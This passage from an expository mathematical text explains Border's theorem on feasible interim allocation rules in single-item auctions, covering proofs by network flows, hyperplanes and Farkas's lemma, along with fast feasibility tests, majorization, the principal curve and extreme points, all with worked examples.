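| low | high | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| low | low | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This rule treats the bidders differently, although their interim probabilities are the same. If we toss a coin to assign the bidders' roles, as in Maskin and Riley's argument, the rule becomes symmetric and matches the one found by hand earlier.

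### Gale's demand theorem

In their 2011 draft, Che and colleagues used David Gale's demand theorem, a 1957 relative of max-flow min-cut that needs no source or sink. Every combination is a node with supply $f(t)$, which counts as negative demand, and every edge leaving it has capacity $f(t)$. A flow that meets all the demands exists if and only if every set of nodes has net demand at most the total capacity of the edges entering it.

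For the rule (0.8, 0.1), take the set containing the two high bidder-types and the combination in which both bidders are high. Its net demand is $0.8 - 0.25 = 0.55$. Edges enter it from the two mixed combinations and can carry 0.5 in total, so the test fails, again by 0.05. Leaving the high-high combination out of the set would raise the net demand to 0.8 and the capacity of the entering edges to 1. The test would then pass despite the violation, because the combination's supply of 0.25 would be counted twice, once on each of its edges to the high types. Border's inequalities come from the sets that contain every combination whose supply would otherwise be counted more than once, and they imply all of Gale's other inequalities.

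In the published paper, Che and colleagues replace Gale's theorem with a 1982 result by Refael Hassin, which also allows minimum flows and joint limits on several edges. They needed it to handle auctions of several units with caps or guarantees for groups of bidders. For a single item, Hassin's result still gives Border's condition.

### Border's separating hyperplane

Border subtitled his 1991 paper *A Geometric Approach*. Think of an interim rule as a point in a space with one coordinate for each bidder-type. The feasible set is convex, because a seller who tosses a coin to choose between two ex post rules produces the average of their interim rules. The set is also closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. If a point $\hat y$ lies outside a closed convex set, some flat surface, or hyperplane, separates the two. In an auction, this means that there is a weight $w_i(t_i)$ for every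 bidder-type, possibly negative, such that

$$\sum_i \sum_{t_i} f_i(t_i)\, w_i(t_i)\, \hat y_i(t_i) \;>\; \sum_i \sum_{t_i} f_i(t_i)\, w_i(t_i)\, y_i(t_i) \quad \text{for every feasible } y.$$

We can treat the weight $w_i(t_i)$ as the points the seller scores whenever bidder $i$ wins with type $t_i$. The expected score under $\hat y$ is then higher than any auction can achieve.

To use this, we need the highest score that an actual auction can reach. If an ex post rule $x$ produces $y$, the expected score on the right equals

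$$\sum_t f(t) \sum_i w_i(t_i)\, x_i(t).$$

The seller can choose the winning probabilities for each combination separately, since no constraint links one combination to another. Within a combination, the inner sum is an average of the weights of the bidder-types present and of zero, which is the score for keeping the item. An average is largest when it puts all its weight on the largest entry. The best auction therefore awards the item to the bidder-type with the highest weight and keeps it if no weight is positive. This is a priority rule, and Border called it a hierarchical auction. Its expected score is

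$$H(w) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, w_1(t_1), \dots, w_n(t_n))\bigr].$$

The comparison with $\hat y$ then leads to a violated inequality. At least one weight is positive, because never awarding the item scores zero and $\hat y$ has to do better. List the different positive weights in descending order, $w^1 > w^2 > \dots > w^K > 0$, set $w^{K+1} = 0$, and let $A_k$ be the set of bidder-types with weight at least $w^k$. We can build up any positive score in steps: the seller collects $w^k - w^{k+1}$ for every set $A_k$ that contains the winner. The expected score of $\hat y$ is therefore at most

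$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (w^k - w^{k+1}) \sum_{(i,t_i) \in A_k} f_i(t_i)\, \hat y_i(t_i),$$

where the inequality comes from leaving out the negative weights. In the highest-weight auction, the winner comes from $A_k$ whenever a member of $A_k$ is present. Its score is

$$H(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (w^k - w^{k+1}) \Pr[\text{someone in } A_k \text{ is present}].$$

The steps $w^k - w^{k+1}$ are positive and the same in both expressions. Since $\hat y$ has the higher score, its inner sum must exceed the corresponding probability for at least one $k$, so $\hat y$ violates Border's condition for that $A_k$. Every infeasible rule therefore violates the condition, which means that every rule that satisfies it is feasible.

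For example, if high types have a weight of 4 and low types a weight of 1, the rule (0.8, 0.1) would score $4 \cdot 0.8 + 1 \cdot 0.1 = 3.3$, but the highest-weight auction scores only $4 \cdot 0.75 + 1 \cdot 0.25 = 3.25$. The infeasible rule gains $3 \cdot 0.05$ from the extra weight of 3 on high types and loses $1 \cdot 0.1$ from the weight of 1 on all types, because it sells only 90% of the time. With some other weights, the infeasible rule does not score higher. If the weights are the types' valuations, 3 and 2, the score is the expected value of the item to the winner, and the infeasible rule scores 2.6 while the efficient auction scores 2.75.

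The hyperplane argument also works with infinitely many types, but the weights are then functions that may take infinitely many values. Wang, who extends Border's argument to bidders with different type spaces, approximates these functions as closely as necessary with step functions. The proof must also establish that the feasible set is closed, since otherwise a sequence of feasible rules might approach a rule that no auction produces. Wang does this by showing that the set of ex post rules is compact and that averaging preserves compactness. Che and colleagues also follow a lemma in Border's paper when, in a supplement, they extend their result from finitely many types to general type spaces.

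### Farkas's lemma

With finitely many types, feasibility is a question about a finite system of linear equations and inequalities, and we can leave out the geometry of infinite-dimensional spaces. The unknowns are the winning probabilities $x_i(t) \ge 0$. They must satisfy

$$\sum_{t_{-i}} f(t_i, t_{-i})\, x_i(t_i, t_{-i}) = f_i(t_i)\, y_i(t_i) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i x_i(t) \le 1$$

for every bidder-type and every combination. Farkas's lemma is a result about such systems: either a solution exists, or one can multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them up to obtain a contradiction, but never both. This is the standard result that Border used for bidders who differ, and the published version of his paper refers to it as the theorem of the alternative, the general name for this family of results.

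In the auction system, a contradiction consists of a number $w_i(t_i)$ for every bidder-type and a number $p(t) \ge 0$ for every combination, with

$$w_i(t_i) \le p(t) \text{ for all } i \text{ and } t, \qquad \sum_i \sum_{t_i} f_i(t_i)\, w_i(t_i)\, y_i(t_i) > \sum_t f(t)\, p(t).$$

When the types are $t$, $p(t)$ is an upper bound on the winner's weight, so the winner's expected weight cannot exceed the expected value of $p(t)$ in any auction. An ex post rule that produced $y$ would have to exceed this limit, so none exists. The contradiction is easiest to obtain when $p(t)$ is as small as possible. The smallest value allowed is the highest weight among the types in $t$, or zero if that is larger, and the expected value is then $H(w)$ again. Sorting the weights then produces a violated inequality as before. Wang accordingly describes the theorem of the alternative as a variation of the separating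 hyperplane theorem.

### Each inequality as a best attainable score

Goeree and Kushnir (2013), in *A Geometric Approach to Mechanism Design*, start from the function $H$. The support function of a set gives, for any list of weights, the highest weighted total of any point in the set. A closed convex set contains exactly those points whose weighted total never exceeds the support function, whatever the weights. Goeree and Kushnir (2022), in a later version with the same title, compare this to the theory of the firm, where one can recover what a firm can produce from the profit it would earn at every list of prices.

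For auctions, they can assemble the support function from known parts. For a single combination of types, the possible winning probabilities are non-negative numbers that sum to at most one, and the support function of this set is the largest of the weights and zero. The choices for different combinations are independent, so their support functions add up. A standard rule for linear transformations then handles the averaging over the other bidders' types, and the result is $H(w)$. An interim rule $y$ is therefore feasible if and only if

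$$\sum_i \sum_{t_i} f_i(t_i)\, w_i(t_i)\, y_i(t_i) \;\le\; H(w) \quad \text{for every list of weights } w.$$

Suppose the weights are 1 for the bidder-types in a set $S$ and 0 for all others. Then the left side is the probability that the winner comes from $S$, and $H(w)$ is the probability that someone in $S$ is present. Each of Border's inequalities therefore limits how often a rule can give the item to members of $S$ to the most that any auction can achieve. The inequalities for other weights are redundant because we can build them from those for zero-one weights, using the steps in the hyperplane proof.

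In the high-low example with identical treatment of both bidders, the support function is

$$H(w_L, w_H) = \tfrac14 \max(0, w_L) + \tfrac12 \max(0, w_L, w_H) + \tfrac14 \max(0, w_H),$$

with one term for two low bidders, one for a mixed pair and one for two high bidders. Weights of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) give the three inequalities already stated for identical bidders. When both weights are positive and the high type has the larger one, the formula reduces to $\tfrac14 w_L + \tfrac34 w_H$. The coefficients 1/4 and 3/4 are the winning probabilities in the efficient auction, which is the auction that attains the highest score for such weights.

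Goeree and Kushnir also apply the support function to collective decisions other than auctions. Checking the inequality for every list of weights still works there, but checking only weights of zero and one may not be enough. Che and colleagues give an example with several units and caps on groups of bidders in which a rule passes every zero-one test but fails one with fractional weights.

### Which proofs construct an award rule

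The network proof constructs an award rule if we find the largest flow by searching for paths, as in the high-low example. When the probabilities are fractions, the search ends after finitely many steps and produces either an ex post rule or a violated inequality. The max-flow min-cut theorem can also be proved without this search, and *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts* notes that Ford and Fulkerson's 1954 proof was not constructive.

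The arguments from hyperplanes, Farkas's lemma and support functions show only that an award rule exists. They describe the highest-weight auction explicitly, but use it as a benchmark for rejecting infeasible rules, and its interim rule generally differs from the one being tested. In the example with weights 4 and 1, the benchmark is the efficient auction, which produces (0.75, 0.25). For a feasible rule such as (0.7, 0.2), no weights yield a contradiction, but the proofs do not specify who should win when two high bidders meet.

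The network has a node for every combination of types, so constructing the rule from it becomes impractical as the number of bidders grows. Roughgarden notes in his Barbados lectures that, because the network is exponentially large, the flow proof does not by itself give a fast test of feasibility. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011) gave a constructive proof in *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design*. For any given interim rule, they also identify a subset of Border's inequalities that is enough to decide whether the rule is feasible, and the size of this subset grows only in proportion to the number of bidder-types.

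## How many inequalities must be checked

For ten bidders with five types each, Border's condition consists of $2^{50}$ inequalities, one for every set of bidder-types. Checking a million per second would take more than 35 years. Almost all of these checks are unnecessary, because a rule that violates any of the inequalities also violates one on a much shorter list.

### Cutoff sets

The excess of a set is the left side of its inequality minus the right side. A rule is infeasible exactly when some set has a positive excess, so only the set with the largest excess needs to be checked.

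Suppose we have chosen the sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and consider adding one more type $t_i$ of bidder $i$. The left side grows by $f_i(t_i)\,y_i(t_i)$. The right side grows by the probability that bidder $i$ has this type while every other bidder's type is outside her set, which is $f_i(t_i)\,Q_i$ with

$$Q_i = \prod_{j \ne i} \bigl(1 - \Pr[S_j]\bigr).$$

Adding the type therefore increases the excess exactly when $y_i(t_i) > Q_i$. The threshold $Q_i$ depends on the other bidders' sets but not on $S_i$, so it is the same for all of bidder $i$'s types. With the other bidders' sets fixed, the excess is largest when $S_i$ contains every type that wins with probability above $Q_i$ and no type that wins with probability below $Q_i$. This is a cutoff set, so the inequalities for all other sets are redundant.

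The cutoff applies to the probability of winning, not to the valuation. In the earlier example, high types win with probability 0.1 and low types with probability 0.8, so the low types enter the set first, and the set of low types is the one that violates the inequality.

A bidder with five types has six possible cutoff sets, including the empty one, so ten such bidders have $6^{10}$ combinations, or about 60 million. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011) point out in *An Algorithmic Characterization of Multi-Dimensional Mechanisms* that this number still grows exponentially with the number of bidders.

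If the bidders are identical and the rule treats them alike, it is enough to check sets defined by the same cutoff for every bidder. We already know that every bidder can share the same set $A$ of types. The right side of the condition, $1 - (1 - \Pr[A])^n$, depends only on the probability of $A$. Among sets with the same probability, the left side is largest for the set of types most likely to win. So if any set fails, the cutoff set with the same probability fails too.

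With finitely many types, a cutoff set of exactly that probability may have to include only a fraction of one type. As this fraction varies, the left side changes linearly while the right side is concave, so the left side minus the right side is largest when the set includes all of that type or none of it. It is therefore enough to check cutoff sets made up of whole types. For identical bidders with five possible types, this means five inequalities, regardless of the number of bidders.

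### Majorization and risk

For continuous types, we can measure each type by its quantile $s$, the share of types that are less likely to win. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the winning probability rises with the valuation, the quantile of valuation $v$ is simply $F(v)$. If $y(s)$ is the winning probability at quantile $s$, the test for $n$ identical bidders takes the same form as Maskin and Riley's inequality:

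$$\int_c^1 y(s)\,ds \;\le\; \frac{1 - c^n}{n} \quad \text{for every cutoff } c \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1.$$

The right side is the area under $s^{n-1}$ to the right of $c$, where $s^{n-1}$ is the interim rule of the auction that always awards the item to the bidder with the highest quantile. For every cutoff $c$, the area under $y$ to the right of $c$ must not exceed this area.

The table applies the test to three rules for two bidders. In the efficient auction, $y(s) = s$. In the fair lottery, $y(s) = \tfrac12$. Under the third rule, a bidder always wins if she is above the median and never wins if she is below it.

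| Cutoff $c$ | Limit $(1-c^2)/2$ | Efficient auction | Fair lottery | Certain win above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.375 | **0.5** |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | **0.5** |
| 0.75 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.125 | **0.25** |

All three rules award one item on average, since each bidder wins half the time. The efficient auction meets the limit exactly at every cutoff. The lottery stays below it except at cutoffs 0 and 1, where the two are equal. The third rule exceeds the limit at every cutoff strictly between 0 and 1. The excess is largest at the median, where the area is 0.5 and the limit is 0.375. This rule fails because both bidders are sometimes above the median and only one can win.

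Mathematicians call this comparison majorization. One function majorizes another if it has at least as much area to the right of every cutoff and the same total area. Weak majorization drops the requirement that the total areas be equal. For identical bidders, a rule that never falls as the quantile rises is feasible exactly when $s^{n-1}$ weakly majorizes it. The total areas are equal if the seller always sells the item.

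Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, interprets majorization as a limit on how sharply a mechanism can discriminate between types. Zhang studies a buyer choosing among sellers, where the benchmark always selects the lowest type, but the same logic applies to auctions. A designer can discriminate less than the benchmark by pooling a range of types, which gives each type the average winning probability in the range, but cannot discriminate more. For example, pooling the upper and lower halves of types separately in the efficient auction gives winning probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, as in the high-low example. Pooling all types gives the fair lottery.

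Hart and Reny (2015), in *Implementation of Reduced Form Mechanisms*, characterize feasibility by second-order stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another in this sense if everyone who likes money and dislikes risk finds it at least as good. An interim rule becomes a gamble if we draw a bidder's type at random and pay out that type's winning probability in dollars. If the seller always sells the item, the rule is feasible exactly when this gamble dominates the one based on $s^{n-1}$.

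With two bidders, the benchmark gamble pays an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 dollar. The fair lottery pays 50 cents for certain. The third rule pays nothing or a dollar with equal probability. All three pay 50 cents on average. A risk-averse person prefers the certain payment to the benchmark, so the fair lottery is feasible. She prefers the benchmark to the all-or-nothing gamble, so the third rule is infeasible.

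If the item sometimes stays unsold, we can compare losing probabilities instead and require that $1 - y(s)$ dominate $1 - s^{n-1}$. Either way, the condition depends only on the distribution of winning probabilities, so the types need no natural order.

### A common scale for different bidders

When bidders differ, a single cutoff for the winning probability is no longer enough, because the threshold $Q_i$ differs between bidders. We can make it the same for everyone by multiplying both sides of the comparison between $y_i(t_i)$ and $Q_i$ by $1 - \Pr[S_i]$. The right side becomes

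$$P = \prod_{j} \bigl(1 - \Pr[S_j]\bigr),$$

the probability that nobody in the set is present. On the left, suppose that $t_i$ is the likeliest winner among bidder $i$'s types outside $S_i$. Then $1 - \Pr[S_i]$ is the probability that bidder $i$ has a type that wins no more often than $t_i$. This suggests ranking all bidder-types by a rescaled winning probability,

$$\hat y_i(t_i) \;=\; y_i(t_i) \cdot \Pr\bigl[\text{bidder } i \text{ has a type that wins no more often than } t_i\bigr].$$

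Cai and colleagues proved that an interim rule is feasible if and only if Border's condition holds for every set that contains exactly the bidder-types whose rescaled probability exceeds some threshold. The same threshold applies to all bidders, so there are at most as many inequalities as bidder-types, or 50 for ten bidders with five types each.

To see why, take the set with the largest excess. If several sets tie, choose one where adding any type would reduce the excess. By the earlier comparison, each of bidder $i$'s types in the set wins with probability at least $Q_i$, and each of her types outside it wins with probability below $Q_i$.

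If a type is outside the set, so are all types that win no more often. Their total probability, which is the scaling factor, is at most $1 - \Pr[S_i]$, so the rescaled probability is below $Q_i(1 - \Pr[S_i]) = P$. If a type is inside the set, every type outside wins less often, so the scaling factor is at least $1 - \Pr[S_i]$ and the rescaled probability is at least $P$. The set with the largest excess therefore contains exactly the bidder-types whose rescaled probability is at least $P$. If any of Border's inequalities fails, the one for this set fails.

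An example from *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design* shows why the rescaling is necessary.

| Bidder-type | Probability of the type | Winning probability | Rescaled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 high | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 high | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| 2 low | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 1 low | 7/8 | 0 | 0 |

The table lists the bidder-types in order of rescaled probability, and the test adds them to the set one at a time. Bidder 2's high type alone passes, since both sides of the inequality equal $\tfrac12$. After we add bidder 1's high type, the winner must come from the set with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac58 = \tfrac{37}{64}$, but someone in the set is present with probability only $1 - \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac78 = \tfrac{36}{64}$. The rule is infeasible because bidder 2 always wins when her type is high, so bidder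 1's high type can win with probability at most $\tfrac12$, less than the required $\tfrac58$.

If we rank by the original winning probabilities, bidder 2's low type comes before bidder 1's high type. The four sets then have totals of 1/2, 7/8, 61/64 and 61/64, against limits of 1/2, 1, 1 and 1, so the infeasible rule passes the test. *Alea Iacta Est* (Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang, 2018) restates the test with a common cutoff for the original probabilities, and this example contradicts that version. The two rankings agree when bidders are identical and treated alike.

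The scaling factor for a type of bidder $i$ can be any number between the probability that she has a type that wins strictly less often than the type being scaled and the probability that she has one that wins no more often. The proof works unchanged. We can sometimes choose the factors to create ties, which shortens the list of inequalities further. Suppose ten bidders are each high or low with equal probability, and each wins more often when she is high. The winning probabilities may differ across bidders, as long as no high bidder wins more than twice as often as another. We can then give all the high types the same rescaled probability and all the low types a rescaled probability of zero. Two inequalities remain, one for the set of all high types and one for the set of all types, instead of the roughly one million for all sets of the 20 bidder-types.

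### From a fast test to an optimal auction

The short list makes it easy to test a given rule. A computer sorts the bidder-types by rescaled probability and goes down the list, updating both sides of the inequality as it adds each type. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of bidder-types.

A seller looking for the best auction still has to find the rule. With ten bidders of five types each, her linear program has 50 unknown winning probabilities and 50 unknown expected payments. It has 50 participation constraints, plus 200 incentive constraints to ensure that no type of any bidder gains by imitating one of that bidder's four other types. She can't complete the program by adding 50 of Border's inequalities, because the ranking that selects them depends on the winning probabilities she is trying to find.

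The ellipsoid method avoids this problem. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain the solution, and tests the point at its center. If the center violates a constraint, all the points that satisfy that constraint lie on one side of a plane through the center, so the method discards the other side. If the center satisfies every constraint, the method discards the points with lower revenue than the center. It then encloses the remaining points in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats the test.

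Each step reduces the volume by at least a factor that depends only on the number of unknowns, so the number of steps does not depend on the number of constraints. The method needs only a separation oracle, not a full list of constraints. A separation oracle is an algorithm that either confirms that a point satisfies every constraint or returns a constraint that the point violates. The test of Cai and colleagues does this for Border's inequalities, and a computer can check the 250 other constraints one by one. Many allocation problems beyond the single-item case probably have no fast test.

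Working independently at the same time, Alaei, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Auctions via Multi- to Single-agent Reduction*, showed how to write down the whole program at once. They added variables to reduce the number of constraints, using the fact that the feasible set is the shadow of a higher-dimensional shape with far fewer sides. With $D$ bidder-types, Border's description has $2^D$ inequalities, while the number of constraints in theirs grows only with $D^2$, which means thousands for 50 bidder-types.

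The extra variables describe a game in which the bidders pass around a token. The seller holds it at first, and the bidders take turns in a fixed order. At her turn, a bidder takes the token from its current holder with a probability that depends on the holder's type and her own. Whoever has the token at the end wins the item. In the efficient auction of the high-low example, bidder 1 takes the token from the seller. Bidder 2 then takes it for certain if she has the higher type, with probability 1/2 if the types are equal, and never if she has the lower type.

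For every pair of bidder-types $r$ and $t_i$, where $r$ belongs to an earlier bidder, the program has a variable for the probability that $t_i$ takes the token from $r$. Bidder $i$'s type is independent of everything that happened before her turn, so this probability can be at most

$$\Pr[r \text{ holds the token before } i\text{'s turn}] \cdot f_i(t_i).$$

The probability that $r$ holds the token is the probability that $r$ received it minus the probability that a later bidder took it from $r$. These constraints are therefore linear, as is the requirement that each bidder-type end up with the token with probability $f_i(t_i)\,y_i(t_i)$. The constraints have a solution for every feasible interim rule. Dividing the variables by their upper limits gives the passing probabilities, so the solution can also be used to run the auction without a table of ten million type combinations.

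Alaei and colleagues argue that this approach is more practical. The ellipsoid method has good theoretical guarantees, but they note that practitioners do not consider it practical, whereas standard software can solve a single linear program of moderate size.

### One curve for continuous types

With continuous types, even one cutoff per bidder leaves infinitely many combinations. Let $u_i$ now be the quantile of bidder $i$'s type in her own distribution, and let $y_i(u_i)$ be her winning probability there. Border's condition for the set of types above the cutoffs $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ becomes

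$$B(u) \;=\; u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n \;+\; \sum_i \int_{u_i}^1 y_i(s)\,ds \;\le\; 1.$$

The product is the probability that every bidder is below her cutoff, and the sum is the probability that the winner is above hers. The condition must hold at every point of an $n$-dimensional cube. Andreyanov and colleagues proved that checking it along a single curve through the cube, which they call the principal curve, is enough. They assume that types are independent, that each bidder's type comes from an interval with a continuous and positive density, and that no bidder's winning probability falls as her type rises. The bidders may otherwise differ in any way.

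To find the curve, we fix the product and choose the cutoffs that maximize the sum. Lowering $u_1$ by a small percentage and raising $u_2$ by the same percentage leaves the product almost unchanged. Bidder 1's integral grows by that percentage of $u_1 y_1(u_1)$, and bidder 2's integral shrinks by that percentage of $u_2 y_2(u_2)$. If these two amounts differ, a small shift in one direction or the other increases the sum, so $u_i\,y_i(u_i)$ must be the same for all bidders at the most demanding cutoffs. Conversely, because winning probabilities never fall with type, the maximization problem is concave, so any cutoffs that satisfy this condition maximize the sum.

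The quantity $u_i\,y_i(u_i)$ is the continuous version of the rescaled probability of Cai and colleagues, since $u_i$ is the probability that bidder $i$'s type is no higher. With ordered types, Andreyanov and colleagues can describe the resulting cutoffs explicitly. Let the common value of $u_i\,y_i(u_i)$ fall from 1 towards 0, and write it as $e^{-r}$, with $r$ rising from 0. For each bidder, find the quantile at which $u\,y_i(u) = e^{-r}$, and let $\delta_i(r)$ be minus the logarithm of that quantile. The function $\delta_i$ is the $\delta$-transform of $y_i$. It describes the graph of $y_i$ as a path that starts in the top right corner, where at each $r$

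$$\text{quantile} = e^{-\delta_i(r)}, \qquad \text{winning probability} = e^{\delta_i(r) - r}.$$

If $y_i$ jumps at some quantile, the path stays at that quantile while the probability falls from the higher value to the lower one. We can set $y_i(1) = 1$ so that every path starts in the corner. This has no effect on the auction because a single quantile has probability zero.

The principal curve combines the bidders' quantiles:

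$$\nu(r) = \bigl(e^{-\delta_1(r)}, \dots, e^{-\delta_n(r)}\bigr).$$

Theorem 1 of their paper states that the interim rule is feasible if and only if $B(\nu(r)) \le 1$ for every $r \ge 0$. The value of $B$ along the curve depends only on the sum of the transforms, $\Delta(r) = \delta_1(r) + \dots + \delta_n(r)$:

$$B(\nu(r)) = e^{-\Delta(r)} + \int_0^r e^{-z}\,\Delta'(z)\,dz.$$

It starts at 1. As long as the curve is moving, $B$ rises when $\Delta(r) > r$ and falls when $\Delta(r) < r$.

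Suppose two bidders have the rules $y_1(u) = \sqrt{u}$ and $y_2(u) = u^2$. For bidder 1, $u\,y_1(u) = u^{3/2}$, which equals $e^{-r}$ at $u = e^{-2r/3}$, so $\delta_1(r) = \tfrac23 r$. For bidder 2, $u\,y_2(u) = u^3$, so $\delta_2(r) = \tfrac13 r$. The sum is $r$, and $B$ equals 1 along the whole curve. Together the rules are feasible, with no slack. We can confirm feasibility by giving bidder 1 a score of $u_1$ and bidder 2 a score of $u_2^2$, and awarding the item to the higher score. Bidder 1 then wins if $u_2 < \sqrt{u_1}$, which happens with probability $\sqrt{u_1}$, and bidder 2 wins if $u_1 < u_2^2$, which happens with probability $u_2^2$.

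More generally, if $y_i(u) = u^{1/\alpha_i - 1}$ with each $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, then $\delta_i(r) = \alpha_i r$, and this power rule is feasible exactly when the $\alpha_i$ sum to at most one. Since $\alpha_i$ is bidder $i$'s overall probability of winning, this condition means that the rule awards at most one item on average.

For other rules, that is not enough. Suppose bidder 1 always wins above her median and never below it, while bidder 2 has $y_2(u) = u$. Each wins half the time overall. For bidder 1, $u\,y_1(u)$ equals $u$ down to the median and zero below it, so $\delta_1(r) = r$ until $r = \ln 2$ and stays at $\ln 2$ after that. For bidder 2, $\delta_2(r) = r/2$. The sum is greater than $r$ until $r = 2 \ln 2$, so $B$ rises above 1 immediately and peaks at that point, where both cutoffs are at the median. The table gives three points on the curve.

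| Bidder 1's cutoff | Bidder 2's cutoff | Chance someone is above her cutoff | Chance the winner is above her cutoff | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.646 | 0.75 | 1.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.969 | 1.094 |

Bidder 1 wins whenever her type is above its median, so bidder 2 can win with probability at most 1/2, whatever her type. The rule $y_2(u) = u$ would give bidder 2 a probability above 1/2 whenever her type is above its own median.

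## Extreme points, dominant strategies and deterministic auctions

With finitely many types, the feasible set is a polytope bounded by Border's inequalities and the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative. Its corners are the extreme points, the interim rules that are not mixtures of two other feasible ones. Each corner comes from a priority rule, which ranks the bidder-types and awards the item to the highest-ranked one present. A seller can produce any other feasible interim rule by randomizing among priority rules.

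### Diminishing returns

Let $g(S)$ be the right side of Border's condition, the probability that someone in the set $S$ of bidder-types is present. Adding a bidder-type to $S$ increases $g(S)$ by the probability that this type is present and nobody in $S$ is. This probability never rises as $S$ grows, so $g$ is submodular.

In the high-low example, adding bidder 1's high type to the empty set raises the probability that some type in the set is present by 1/2. Adding it to a set that contains only bidder 2's high type raises that probability by 1/4, because bidder 2 is high half the time. Adding it to a set that contains both of bidder 2's types changes nothing, because one of them is always present.

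Write $z_i(t_i) = f_i(t_i)\,y_i(t_i)$ for the probability that bidder $i$ has type $t_i$ and wins. Border's condition is then

$$\sum_{(i,t_i) \in S} z_i(t_i) \;\le\; g(S) \quad \text{for every } S.$$

A polymatroid is the set of lists of non-negative numbers that satisfy such inequalities for a submodular $g$ that is zero for the empty set and never falls as the set grows. The feasible set is therefore a polymatroid in the coordinates $z$, as Alaei and colleagues point out. Converting back to $y$ only stretches each axis, so every corner of the set in $z$ corresponds to a corner in $y$.

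The corners of a polymatroid are exactly the points that can be built from an ordered list of some of the bidder-types in the following way. Each type on the list gets a $z$ equal to the amount by which it increases $g$ when it joins the types before it, and every type not on the list gets a $z$ of zero.

Suppose the order is bidder 1 high, bidder 2 high, bidder 2 low. The increases in $g$ are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Dividing each increase by the probability of its type gives winning probabilities of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and bidder 1's low type never wins. These are the interim probabilities of the priority rule with the same ranking, because each increase in $g$ is the probability that the added type is present and no higher-ranked type is.

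Only one ex post rule can produce a given corner. At a corner, Border's condition holds with equality for the first type on the list, for the first two, and so on. Whenever a type from one of these sets is present, the winner's type must therefore be in that set, so only the highest-ranked type present can win.

Priority rules are only some of the deterministic rules. In the high-low example, each of the four combinations of types can end with a win for bidder 1, a win for bidder 2 or no sale, so there are 81 deterministic ex post rules. Only 27 of them follow a ranking, so the feasible set has 27 corners. One of the others is a matching rule that awards the item to bidder 1 if the two types are the same and to bidder 2 if they differ. No ranking produces this rule, because it would have to place bidder 1's high type above bidder 2's high type, bidder 2's high type above bidder 1's low type,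 bidder 1's low type above bidder 2's low type, and bidder 2's low type above bidder 1's high type. Every bidder-type wins half the time under the matching rule, so it has the same interim rule as the fair lottery.

### The two-type case as a picture

The high-low example has four winning probabilities, too many to draw. If the rule treats both bidders alike, two are enough, and we can plot a high bidder's chance of winning horizontally and a low bidder's vertically. Neither can exceed 3/4, and their sum cannot exceed 1. The feasible set is therefore a square with sides of length 3/4 whose upper right corner is cut off by a diagonal line, leaving a shape with five corners.

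| High bidder's chance | Low bidder's chance | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never sell |
| 3/4 | 0 | Sell only to high bidders |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | Prefer high bidders, otherwise sell to a low one |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | Prefer low bidders, otherwise sell to a high one |
| 0 | 3/4 | Sell only to low bidders |

A coin toss breaks ties in all of these auctions. The efficient auction in the third row is a corner of this picture but not of the full four-dimensional set, because there it is the average of two priority rules, one favoring bidder 1 in a tie and the other favoring bidder 2.

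Incentive compatibility requires high types to win at least as often as low types. This removes everything above the line from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), leaving a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (3/4, 0), (3/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2). The corner (1/2, 1/2) is the fair lottery. In the pentagon it was the midpoint of the slanted side, halfway between favoring high types and favoring low types. It is now a corner because favoring low types is no longer allowed.

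The same pattern holds for identical bidders with any number of types, as Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg show in *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design*. For a fixed order of the types, from those that should win most often to those that should win least, each type has two constraints. It must win at least as often as the next type in the order, and the set of all types from the first down to and including this one must satisfy Border's inequality.

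The two constraints cannot both hold with equality, because when Border's inequality does, the types in the set always beat the types outside it and so win strictly more often. A corner needs at least $c$ equalities to determine the winning probabilities of $c$ types, so exactly one constraint from each pair must hold with equality. At a corner, each type therefore either always beats the next one or wins equally often. For the lowest type, either it never wins or the auction always sells the item. Two types give $2^2 = 4$ corners, as in the quadrilateral, and five types give 32.

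### Lotteries over corners

Every point of a polytope is a mixture of its corners, and the mixture needs at most one more corner than the point has coordinates. The rule (0.7, 0.2), for example, is a mixture of three corners of the quadrilateral. The seller runs the efficient auction with probability 12/15, sells only to high bidders with probability 2/15, and keeps the item with probability 1/15. A high bidder then wins with probability $\tfrac{14}{15} \cdot \tfrac34 = 0.7$ and a low one with probability $\tfrac{12}{15} \cdot \tfrac14 = 0.2$.

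For ten bidders with five types each, 51 priority rules are always enough. The seller can draw one of them before the auction and then needs only a ranking of the 50 bidder-types. Alaei and colleagues also give a method for drawing a priority rule without listing the whole lottery. Each step shifts winning probability between two bidder-types, in either direction, until another of Border's inequalities holds with equality. A biased coin toss determines the direction, with odds that make the expected change zero. The process reaches a corner in at most as many steps as there are bidder-types.

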